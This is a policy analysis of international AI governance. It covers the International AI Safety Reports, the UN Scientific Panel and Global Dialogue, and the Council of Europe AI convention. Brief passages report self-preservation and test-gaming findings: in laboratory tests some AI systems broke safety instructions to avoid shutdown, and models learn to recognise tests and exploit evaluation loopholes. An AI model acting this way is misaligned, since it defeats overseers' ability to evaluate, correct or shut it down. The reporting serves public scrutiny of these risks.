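| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 | Second report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
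| Length | 86 pages before the glossary and references | 298 pages | 220 pages |
| Experts involved | 75 | 96 | More than 100 |
| Who named panel members | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| United States on the panel | Yes | Yes | No |
| China on the panel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ministers who wrote forewords | British, South Korean | British, French | British, Indian |

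All three reports cover general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. The interim one, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, mostly describes disagreements among experts. Some thought a slowdown in progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The experts listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as risks that could emerge, and noted that researchers disputed how likely these were. They agreed that existing techniques for explaining a model's output were severely limited.

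The first full report, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses. It considered several harms already well established, including scams, sexual images made without consent, and biased outputs. The evidence on weapons had grown since May. In one set of experiments, an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access, and one company raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". The experts broadly agreed that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control, but their views on whether it would happen in the next several years ranged from implausible to likely.

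The 2025 report also called the policymakers' problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, but if it waits for better evidence, AI may advance suddenly and leave no time to respond.

The report's team published an update in October 2025, on new capabilities and their implications for risk, and a second one before the next full report. The writers argued that AI was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report", according to *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview on the AI news site Transformer.

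The second full report included predictions from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. It also found more evidence of harm than a year earlier, including the use of AI in real attacks by criminals and state-linked hackers. It found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

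The change between the two full reports is easiest to measure in programming. In the second report, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could reliably do some jobs that take a human programmer about half an hour. A year earlier the limit had been less than ten minutes. The press release, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), reports that agents complete some tasks of "multiple hours". The half-hour and multiple-hour figures probably reflect different standards, because an agent may occasionally finish a long task but be reliable only on much shorter ones.

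The January 2025 International AI Safety Report cited one company that had raised its rating of the risk from biological weapons. A year later, several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The 2026 report still described it as hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials holds people back. Both reports concluded that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant skills.

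Bengio and his colleagues report that models had more often begun to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. This is the most important finding for anyone who wants an international inspectorate, because inspectors would have to rely on much the same tests. Bengio and his colleagues also warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

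### The American withdrawal

The United States was the only country to drop out of backing the 2026 report. Thirty countries named panel members for each of the first two reports, and the other 29 are all on the 2026 list. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) also gives a count of 29. The official wording, "over 30 countries and international organisations", is accurate because it counts the two together, but it is easy to misread. BISI's summary, for example, reports more than 30 countries plus the organisations.

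Saif Khan of the Commerce Department was the American member for the first two reports. The United States kept its seat for a while after the change of government. On 4 July 2025, five months after the Trump administration had refused to sign the Paris statement, the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* still included Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. Bengio has confirmed that the United States gave feedback on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. The Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's questions about the decision.

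Nobody outside the US administration seems to know whether it stayed away from the Safety Report because it objected to the content or because it wanted to be in fewer international arrangements. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. At the New Delhi summit on 20 February, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios announced that "we totally reject global governance of AI" and criticised "risk-focused obsessions", according to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*. He was criticising the UN's Global Dialogue and did not mention the Safety Report, which sets no rules. But the administration's dislike of discussions of risk gave it an obvious reason to stay away from a 220-page report on the subject.

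The practical damage was small. Panel members give technical feedback and do not endorse any policy, so the Americans gave up only a chance to comment. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 report, so the team still heard from the companies that know most about frontier models. China's government kept its seat, but no Chinese company is among the 2026 industry reviewers, although Zhipu AI had been one in 2025. China Daily, a state newspaper, covered the report favourably and noted that it highlighted China's AI safety framework and voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies.

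A scientific summary is more useful to diplomats if both leading powers accept it as a starting point. The United States and China did so, at least nominally, for the first two editions of the International AI Safety Report. This was an achievement when the two governments had jointly signed only one summit text on AI.

### Whether anyone uses it

Officials have received the Safety Report, but that doesn't show whether it changed any minister's decisions. It was presented at the summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with forewords by ministers from Britain and each host country. Britain's technology department, DSIT, described the first full report as an evidence base for policymakers around the world in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of a House of Commons committee. Australia's government posted the 2026 edition on its website, on a page titled *International AI safety report 2026*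 that names the Australian contributors.

The summit texts offer little evidence that the International AI Safety Report influenced governments. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "safety", so it does not cite the report by name. The ministers' statement in Seoul has passages on weapons and human oversight that cover dangers also described in the interim report. But governments had already named misuse and loss of control at Bletchley, before Bengio's team began writing, so the overlap proves little.

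The ministers in Seoul had also planned to propose thresholds for severe risk in time for the Paris summit, but their governments missed that deadline. Two weeks before the summit, the International AI Safety Report listed "sensible risk thresholds" among the questions on which more research would help, which suggests that the scientists did not know the answer either.

Any influence the reports had on laws is harder to trace, because they make no recommendations. Bengio and his colleagues note that by early 2026 a few jurisdictions had begun to turn voluntary risk management into legal requirements, and legislators may well have read the earlier reports.

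The best evidence of influence comes from the UN. In July 2026 the new UN Panel, which Bengio also co-chairs, released a preliminary report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the press release's warning that policymakers need scientific evidence but may find it too late to act once the evidence is clear. This is nearly the same wording as the evidence dilemma. The UN's *Panel Members* also lists the Brazilian computer scientist Teresa Ludermir, a senior adviser to all three editions of the Safety Report. The idea therefore probably reached the UN through people who had worked on the Safety Report. Even so, a body created by the whole General Assembly now uses it, and the Safety Report never had that standing.

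### Objections and replies

People who worry more about discrimination, privacy or the environment than about weapons have reason to object to the report's scope. The team originally defended it by saying that general-purpose AI had advanced especially fast and that researchers understood its risks less well. The 2026 report narrowed the scope further, to "emerging risks" at the frontier, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, explaining that the UN Panel would look at the broader effects.

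That division of labour is sensible, but the team seems to have cut too much. The 2025 report had sections on market concentration and on the gap between the few countries that lead in AI research and the rest, but the contents list of the 2026 report has neither. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, nonetheless wrote in his foreword that the new edition reviewed "concentration of power". Bengio, speaking as a researcher, told Transformer that people pay too little attention to the use of AI to create monopolies or hold on to political power, a subject that would have fit well in his own report.

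Britain's role as host also raises doubts about the report's independence. The British institute supplied eight of the ten secretariat staff named in the 2025 report and nine of the fourteen named in 2026. The rest came from Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. The British Crown owns the copyright, and the panel's seats derive from the guest list Britain drew up for the Bletchley summit. Bengio writes in his forewords that the British government agreed to let the scientists work with complete independence. The rules give Britain's nominee no more power over the text than Rwanda's, which supports his claim.

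The report's dependence on Britain is a bigger worry than British interference. Two UN agencies back the IPCC, which has been running for almost four decades. The 2024 rules for the Safety Report covered only the first two publications and asked the secretariat to "explore options" for continuing after that. If a British government lost interest, no other country would be obliged to take over. The UN Panel may make this dependence matter less, though it covers far more than frontier risks.

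The lack of recommendations is the least convincing complaint, since the IPCC doesn't make any either. Neutrality presumably helps keep China and 28 other countries naming advisers, although it did not keep the United States involved. It also lets a minister praise the report and then do nothing. Bengio can still make recommendations when he speaks for himself. In the Transformer interview he argued that an international agreement is in the rational interest of various countries, as it was with nuclear risks, although he did not expect a treaty to come out of New Delhi.

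Disagreement among the experts is a more serious problem for a body that is supposed to build consensus. In 2025 they expected further progress to be anything "from slow to extremely rapid". A year later, they still thought progress could slow or plateau, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically. That range is too wide for a finance ministry to plan a budget around. The disagreement is partly deliberate, because Bengio recruited people with different views. The senior advisers to all three editions include Stuart Russell, who has warned for years about losing control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about it. They were unlikely to agree on one forecast, and the rules require the writers to report such disputes. The forecasts and scenarios in the 2026 report at least describe the range more precisely than the 2025 wording did.

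Adding experts would not give the team access to the evidence that companies hold, which it can only request. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 report that developers have reasons to keep important information private, and in 2025 they noted that much of the relevant research on biological and chemical weapons is classified. The secretariat works inside the institute that has tested unreleased models from the leading American companies, but the rules limit the writers to reviewing the scientific literature, so they can use the testers' findings only if someone publishes them.

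## The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which Yoshua Bengio co-chairs, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual forum where every government can discuss AI. The Panel is the closest governments have come to the "IPCC for AI" that several people wanted in 2023. Neither body can inspect a developer, set a standard or restrict a model, and the United States has objected to both.

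Most of the evidence about the panel and the Dialogue consists of votes, speeches and attendance figures. A vote in the General Assembly shows which governments will publicly back a text or a list of names when they give up nothing by doing so, but not that they would fund the new body, send it information or change a law because of its findings. Attendance is even weaker evidence, since delegates may come to object or may already be in town for another conference.

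### How an agency became a panel and a forum

The advisory body that Guterres announced in July 2023 published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, among other light arrangements. It did not recommend an international AI agency at that stage, but said governments might need a stronger institution, able to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Panel the direct product of that advice. The advisory body asked for much less than Guterres, who had told the Security Council in 2023 that a new UN entity should administer monitoring and governance.

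Governments committed to creating the panel and the dialogue the same month, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN text on digital cooperation, at the Summit of the Future. They could agree quickly because they put off the details, which took another eleven months to settle in talks led by Spain and Costa Rica.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the bargaining in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more influence over who sat on it. Richer countries opposed any means for governments to influence the scientists. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the Panel from the big technology companies. Governments were also wary of the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and shrinking donations,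 and wanted to limit the agencies to administrative work. The negotiators could not agree on detailed working rules, so they settled for a vague resolution "out of political expediency". Oweke represented one side, and a European negotiator might describe the talks differently, but the resolution does contain as little procedural detail as he suggests.

The UN General Assembly adopted that text, resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), on 26 August 2025 without a vote, which means only that no government asked for one. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.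 The United States was therefore willing to oppose a text alone, but it let the AI resolution through. Perhaps it had no strong objection yet, or thought the resolution too weak to be worth opposing.

The United States took a much harder public position a month later. On 24 September 2025 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a Security Council debate on AI that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to bring the technology under central control. The President of the General Assembly launched the Global Dialogue in New York the next day anyway, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*.

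### What the two bodies may do

The table sets out the terms of the resolution.

| | UN Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years | All governments, plus companies, academics and civil society |
| Task | Review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and share experience on seven listed subjects, from safety to open-source software |
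| Timetable | One report a year, with thematic briefs as needed | Up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
| Output | A report that may inform policy but not prescribe it | A summary written by two co-chairs |
| Contact with governments | The co-chairs hear the Assembly's views up to twice a year | A high-level session for ministers |
| Off limits | Military AI | Military AI |
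| Money | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations |

As with the Safety Report, governments do not approve the Panel's text, though they can comment when its co-chairs report to the General Assembly. The Panel can therefore work quickly, but governments can also easily disown its findings.

The Panel has no right to see unpublished information. Its members synthesise existing research, so they depend, as the Safety Report does, on what companies and testing institutes publish. Schmidt and Suleyman had proposed a panel that companies would feel some pressure to report to. The Assembly did not give the Panel that role, though its members can still ask companies for information.

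The Dialogue cannot adopt anything. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write the summary. The summary does not bind governments, and they do not have to agree with it. In 2027, however, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments and try to reach "common understandings" on priorities.

Governments limited both bodies to civilian AI, which excludes states' secret military programmes, the case that would be hardest for any inspectorate. The line between civilian and military AI is also difficult to draw, because a defence ministry and a bank can use the same model.

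The Panel and the Dialogue have little funding. The Secretary-General must support both "within existing resources", and in July 2026 he was still complaining that UN members did not pay their dues in full or on time. Donations can make up the difference. The Assembly invited the private sector to contribute, provided that the contributions are public, even though governments wanted to protect the Panel from technology companies.

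Neither body is permanent. The Assembly may reconsider their terms at its review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, well before the first members finish their three years.

### The vote on forty names

The Panel had more than 2,600 candidates. According to AP (2026), Guterres said that the UN's telecommunications agency, its office for digital technologies and UNESCO had reviewed them independently. He recommended forty, and the Assembly voted on his list on 12 February 2026.

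The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most the resolution allows, and eight members come from African countries. Most are AI specialists, but Schmidt and Suleyman's idea that computer scientists should run such a panel was not adopted. The members include a philosopher, and Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

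The United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of Panel members. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China and Russia voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia. The European Union's speaker welcomed the Panel on behalf of the EU and other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea.

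The result was lopsided, but 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no vote. Some of their delegates may have been at another meeting, and others may have preferred not to choose between the United States and the majority. These reasons cannot be distinguished from the vote count.

Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" a technology that will decide economic and strategic competition. According to AP, she also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that it would work with "like-minded nations". She objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had picked the Panel's members.

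The argument about authority is hard to reconcile with the resolution. The Panel has no authority that anyone could cede to it, since its members may only review research. The United States had also let the Assembly create it less than six months earlier. Lovelace may have been thinking about what the two bodies could become, which is a reasonable worry because the advisory body had already outlined a stronger institution for later. As for authoritarian influence, two of the Panel's forty members are Chinese, one is Russian and one is Iranian. By Oweke's count, the same number of members, four, have their main jobs at big American technology companies.

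Her complaint about the selection has more merit. The Assembly told Guterres to publish the call for candidates and the criteria, but did not require him to explain why he chose these forty over the 2,500 or more he turned down. Governments then had to accept or reject the list as a whole. Ukraine objected only to the Russian expert Andrei Neznamov, describing his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, as a possible conflict of interest. To register this, it had to abstain on all forty, although it had joined the EU's statement welcoming the Panel. The resolution requires members to disclose such conflicts but does not disqualify them for having one.

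Several supporters made requests when they voted. Britain urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures. The UN Panel has to write these rules itself, whereas the IPCC's were written by its member governments. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack skills and equipment, as a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted that there had been a vote at all.

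### A report written in six weeks

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and gathered in person in Madrid in April. On 1 July they published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Ressa told reporters at the launch that they had written it in about six weeks, using figures up to May.

Much of the report is about how quickly AI is improving. The members cite Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI. The best score on it rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On a test of doctoral-level scientific reasoning, the best models went from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. One study found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can finish had doubled every four to seven months. The members also list remaining problems, including made-up facts, uneven performance across languages,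 and trouble with long projects.

They then describe who controls the technology. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese ones 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms made 91% of all these models, so they also make most decisions about safeguards and release. An inspectorate like those proposed in 2023 would cover nine-tenths of that computing power if both the United States and China accepted it, but at most a tenth if neither did, however many other governments joined.

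The members write that AI capabilities are improving faster than the methods for managing risk, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Nobody can scientifically guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members also warn, as the Safety Report does, that models are learning to recognise tests. Drawing on that report, they add that frontier developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Without independent assessment of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, they write, confidence in safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

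This is close to an argument for an inspectorate, which the Panel is not allowed to recommend. A reporter at the launch asked why the members had not proposed an international organisation to examine models before release. The question was topical because the US government had just lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5. Bengio replied that the Panel's role was not to make recommendations, and that doing so would make its work "very politicized". Ressa said that this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila, and that prescriptions would come the following week in Geneva, where states would take part. But the Assembly had not given the Dialogue the power to prescribe anything either.

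The members go beyond description in places. They suggest that building national and regional AI safety institutes may help countries catch up, and that a Global Fund on AI proposed by Guterres may help pay for computing power. They also write that the window for coordinating global oversight "remains open". These are mild remarks, and the IPCC also describes policy options. But an American official looking for proof that the Panel serves the Secretary-General's agenda could still cite the sentence about his fund.

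Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because forty people who must agree tend to move towards the centre and drop the most alarming claims. The same process should also drop the most hopeful claims, so it is a reason to think the report is moderate but only a weak reason to think the truth is worse. The consensus is also loose, since members affirm broad agreement without having to endorse every point.

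### What the Panel does not know

The panel's members acknowledge gaps in the evidence, the largest of which is geographical. Research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places, and economic studies concentrate on advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. Results from one country may not hold in another. Relative employment has fallen by roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages, so a finance ministry in Kenya or Peru can't infer much from either result.

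Testing is another weak point. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and a growing number of tests are too easy to distinguish very good models from better ones. Methods for assessing agents, which act over long periods with little supervision, are underdeveloped, and systems of several agents bring risks of their own. Developers have no common standard for reporting how people use their products while protecting privacy. The members add that dozens of governance instruments are in force worldwide, but that people rarely measure whether they work.

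More research would fill some of these gaps, but filling others depends on companies giving outsiders access to their models. Some of the more promising methods for detecting dishonest models require examining a model's internal workings, which outsiders can do only if the company lets them. The Panel can point this out every year, but it can't change it.

The members call the July report preliminary and plan to update it during the year. According to a United Nations (2026) press release, the first comprehensive report is due in 2027. By November 2026 the Panel had started publishing thematic briefs, which Oweke says get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

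### Two days in Geneva

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, after months of consultation. Governments, companies, campaigners and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions, according to a United Nations (2026) advisory. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. This changed who gave their views first, since the host government had drafted the agenda at the summits described earlier.

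Accounts of attendance differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. That is a respectable ministerial turnout for a meeting that could not make decisions. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says the co-chairs celebrated 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. Some of these figures may count registrations and others people in the hall. The Dialogue was also held back to back with the AI for Good summit, a large UN technology event in the same city, which must have increased attendance.

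Guterres opened the Dialogue with his own priorities, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He put safety first, asking for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods "to evaluate and verify risks", and proposing a child safety pledge for companies. He then turned to human rights, help for poorer countries, and disclosure of the energy and water that data centres use. Although the Dialogue covers only civilian AI, he also repeated his call for a ban on weapons that choose their targets without human control. He said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because somebody holds their makers to account, but he did not ask for an agency modelled on the IAEA, though he had been willing to in 2023.

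The formal product of the two days was the co-chairs' summary, which appeared in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development as well as risks, and countries need the capacity to use it as well as access to it.
- Divides in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes investment and cooperation.
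- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to meet.

Three of the programme's four themes match the first three items on this list. The co-chairs did not report convergence among governments on the fourth, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which was the subject Guterres put first and the one most of the 2023 proposals were about.

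Even the convergence the co-chairs reported is partly their own reading. In an EJIL: Talk! post, the legal scholars Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns went through the national statements and found that the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in their joint statement. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either. The EU and Australia referred to human rights law, and so did Uruguay, even though it had spoken for the Group of 77 in February. A bloc's silence evidently does not show that all its members are indifferent to the subject. But the co-chairs could list human rights as common ground because no government had to sign the list, whereas a negotiated text would have exposed the disagreement.

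The same scholars found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. They think universal access to the technology is the theme most likely to yield commitments. That could start a bargain like the IAEA's, but so far participants in the Dialogue have only expressed a wish for access.

### Washington and Beijing

In February the United States objected to the Dialogue as well as the Panel, and eight days later in New Delhi Kratsios attacked the Dialogue again. The United States has not tried to stop either body from meeting, and with two votes out of 121 it could not have. American scientists sit on the Panel in a personal capacity, so their government's opposition does not remove them. But by opposing the Panel, the United States, which has three-quarters of the computing power in the largest clusters, has told the UN in advance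 that it will not be guided by the Panel's findings.

China has supported both bodies, voted for the list of Panel members and joined the developing countries' common statements. It mainly asks for capacity-building, which requires little of it and appeals to most member states. It has not committed through either body to disclose anything about Chinese models, and neither body has a way to ask it to. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) judge in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the UN's forum is advancing and that China hopes to build its own alternative structure.

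The sixth test set out earlier, whether both powers belong, is really about whether both governments accept the body. The UN does well on formal participation, since both powers are members of the Assembly, each has two nationals on the Panel, and both may speak at the Dialogue, but almost any UN body would pass by that standard.

### Is a forum without decisions worth having?

In January 2026, before the Dialogue met, the Center on International Cooperation at New York University warned in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that the meeting must not shrink to two days of scripted national statements. The centre proposed six products for the first two Dialogues, including a common framework for evaluating frontier AI and a paper on options for the institutions. The Assembly had not given the Geneva meeting the means to adopt any of them. Global Partners Digital,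 a group that tracks such processes, describes the Dialogue in *UN AI Governance* as a discussion forum and rates it only partly open to civil society.

Defenders say participation matters. Countries with advanced AI industries wrote most existing rules, while the governments most exposed to the consequences had the least say. IT-Online, a South African news site, argues that giving each government an equal seat corrects this. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Bletchley and the Safety Report each involved only about 30 countries. Governments that take part in discussions are probably more likely to accept the resulting rules, and the IAEA's safeguards depended on such acceptance.

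This argument supports having the Dialogue but gives little reason to expect it to control frontier AI. Almost all frontier systems come from two countries, and the other 191 cannot consent on their behalf. The Dialogue's legitimacy also matters less because there is no proposed rule for it to endorse.

Another fair complaint is that the Panel overlaps with the Safety Report, since both involve Bengio and Ludermir and share some findings. The UN's description of the July report as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI is generous, given that three editions of the Safety Report had already appeared. The Panel's members defend it more narrowly, pointing out that it is the only standing UN body with a mandate to assess AI regularly, and that other assessments are limited in geography, subject or continuity.

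The Panel's members have a point about continuity, since the Safety Report depends on Britain, though their own terms come up for review in 2027. The Panel covers a wider field, including languages, agriculture and schools. Both address frontier risks, on which the Safety Report is more detailed, while the Panel adds the agreement of people from 37 countries. That agreement has some value for ministers whose countries never had an adviser on the Safety Report. But critics of Bengio's views on catastrophic risk can now object that he leads both of the main international assessments, and having a second co-chair on the Panel only partly answers that objection.

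Oweke argues that scientific panels risk producing reports nobody uses if they shut governments out, but lose their credibility if they give governments too much influence. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity manage this with layers of procedure, which make their assessment cycles last from three to seven years. The UN Panel's July report is too recent to show whether governments will use the Panel's reports.

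### New York in May 2027

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea to chair it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). They must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", which the first pair of chairs did not have to do. The result will feed into the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact.

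López and Tammsaar noted in their summary that governments still differ over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which covers most of what the new chairs must settle. The resolution does not specify how governments are to agree. If the chairs look for consensus, the United States could hold up the result, and President Trump's dismissal of worldwide AI regulation in September 2026 gives little reason to expect its help. The easiest text to negotiate would cover skills and access, on which nearly everyone already agrees. A sentence on common tests for frontier models would be far harder to get, but would show more about where governments stand than the number of ministers attending.

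The Panel must present its annual report at the same meeting, so its members have until May to turn a preliminary assessment into a full one. Four months later, the Assembly can decide whether both bodies continue on their present terms.

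## Treaties, US–China talks and China's proposed organisation

No international treaty on AI was in force at the start of December 2026. The closest to being in force is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which 20 countries and the European Union have signed, though only the EU had ratified it by late October. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither promise is legally binding. China also wants to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai.

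Treaty texts are good evidence of what a state must do, because negotiators choose the words knowing that other governments may hold their state to them. A readout, the summary a government publishes after a meeting, is weaker evidence because each side writes its own and can leave out whatever it finds awkward. If both governments report the same point, they probably agreed on it, but if only one does, the other may remember the conversation differently.

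### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its ministers adopted its AI convention in May 2024 after two years of negotiation that also included the EU and 11 non-member states, among them the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Countries outside Europe may join, and the signatories recognise the value of extending their cooperation to other states in the preamble, reproduced in Council of Europe (2024).

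The parties must ensure that activities throughout the life of an AI system are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must keep AI from undermining democratic institutions, set transparency rules that cover the identification of AI-generated content, offer remedies to people whose rights a system has violated, and have a framework for managing risks. Article 16 obliges each state to consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, but the state makes the decision. Each party reports to a conference of the parties on what it has done.

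Article 3 of the convention exempts much of what the 2023 proposals were meant to cover. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law, and it does not cover national defence. Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. Most of the work that OpenAI's founders wanted an authority to inspect would happen at this stage.

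The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three such declarations. Norway and the EU chose the full obligations, and Ukraine chose other measures. The other 18 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, do not have to declare their choice until they ratify.

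The EU added that it would apply the obligations to companies by implementing its own AI Act, passed in 2024. By October 2026 the EU was the only party to have ratified, and it had promised to do largely what its own law already required.

### One ratification out of five

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). Once three months have passed after the fifth, it enters into force on the first day of the next month, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, and the Dutch register still listed no others on 23 October. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

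Governments have been more willing to sign. Sixteen countries signed in the first year, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania have signed since. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the day the Paris summit closed. The 20 countries include five that are not members of the Council (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), but not China.

None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, so the three ratifications needed from Council members will probably come from the other 19, of which 15 have signed. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino could bring the convention into force together with the EU, but this would have little effect on frontier AI companies. American and British ratification would matter more. The Biden administration signed on the first day, but a treaty normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate,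 and the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI. Britain also signed on the first day but had not ratified more than two years later.

The convention does little of what the 2023 proposals asked for. Suleyman called for harmonised laws in his book, and the convention would partly harmonise human rights protection. It does not include his other aim for treaties, stopping the spread of the most dangerous capabilities. It sets no threshold for powerful models and creates no inspectorate. States that break their obligations do not face penalties like the loss of trade or chips that Ho and colleagues discussed.

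That describes the text fairly, though it may be the wrong standard for a human rights treaty. The treaty is also a framework convention, which governments sometimes use to agree on general duties first and add stricter protocols later. They did this with climate, taking five years to get from the convention to the Kyoto Protocol. A protocol on frontier models would have to begin by reversing the exemptions for research and national security, which would be difficult with the same governments negotiating.

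### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, reports that the Americans described the discussion in their readout as "candid and constructive" and the Chinese described it in theirs as "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But the delegations issued no joint statement and announced no shared project or rules. The governments later agreed to a second round but did not hold it before President Biden left office.

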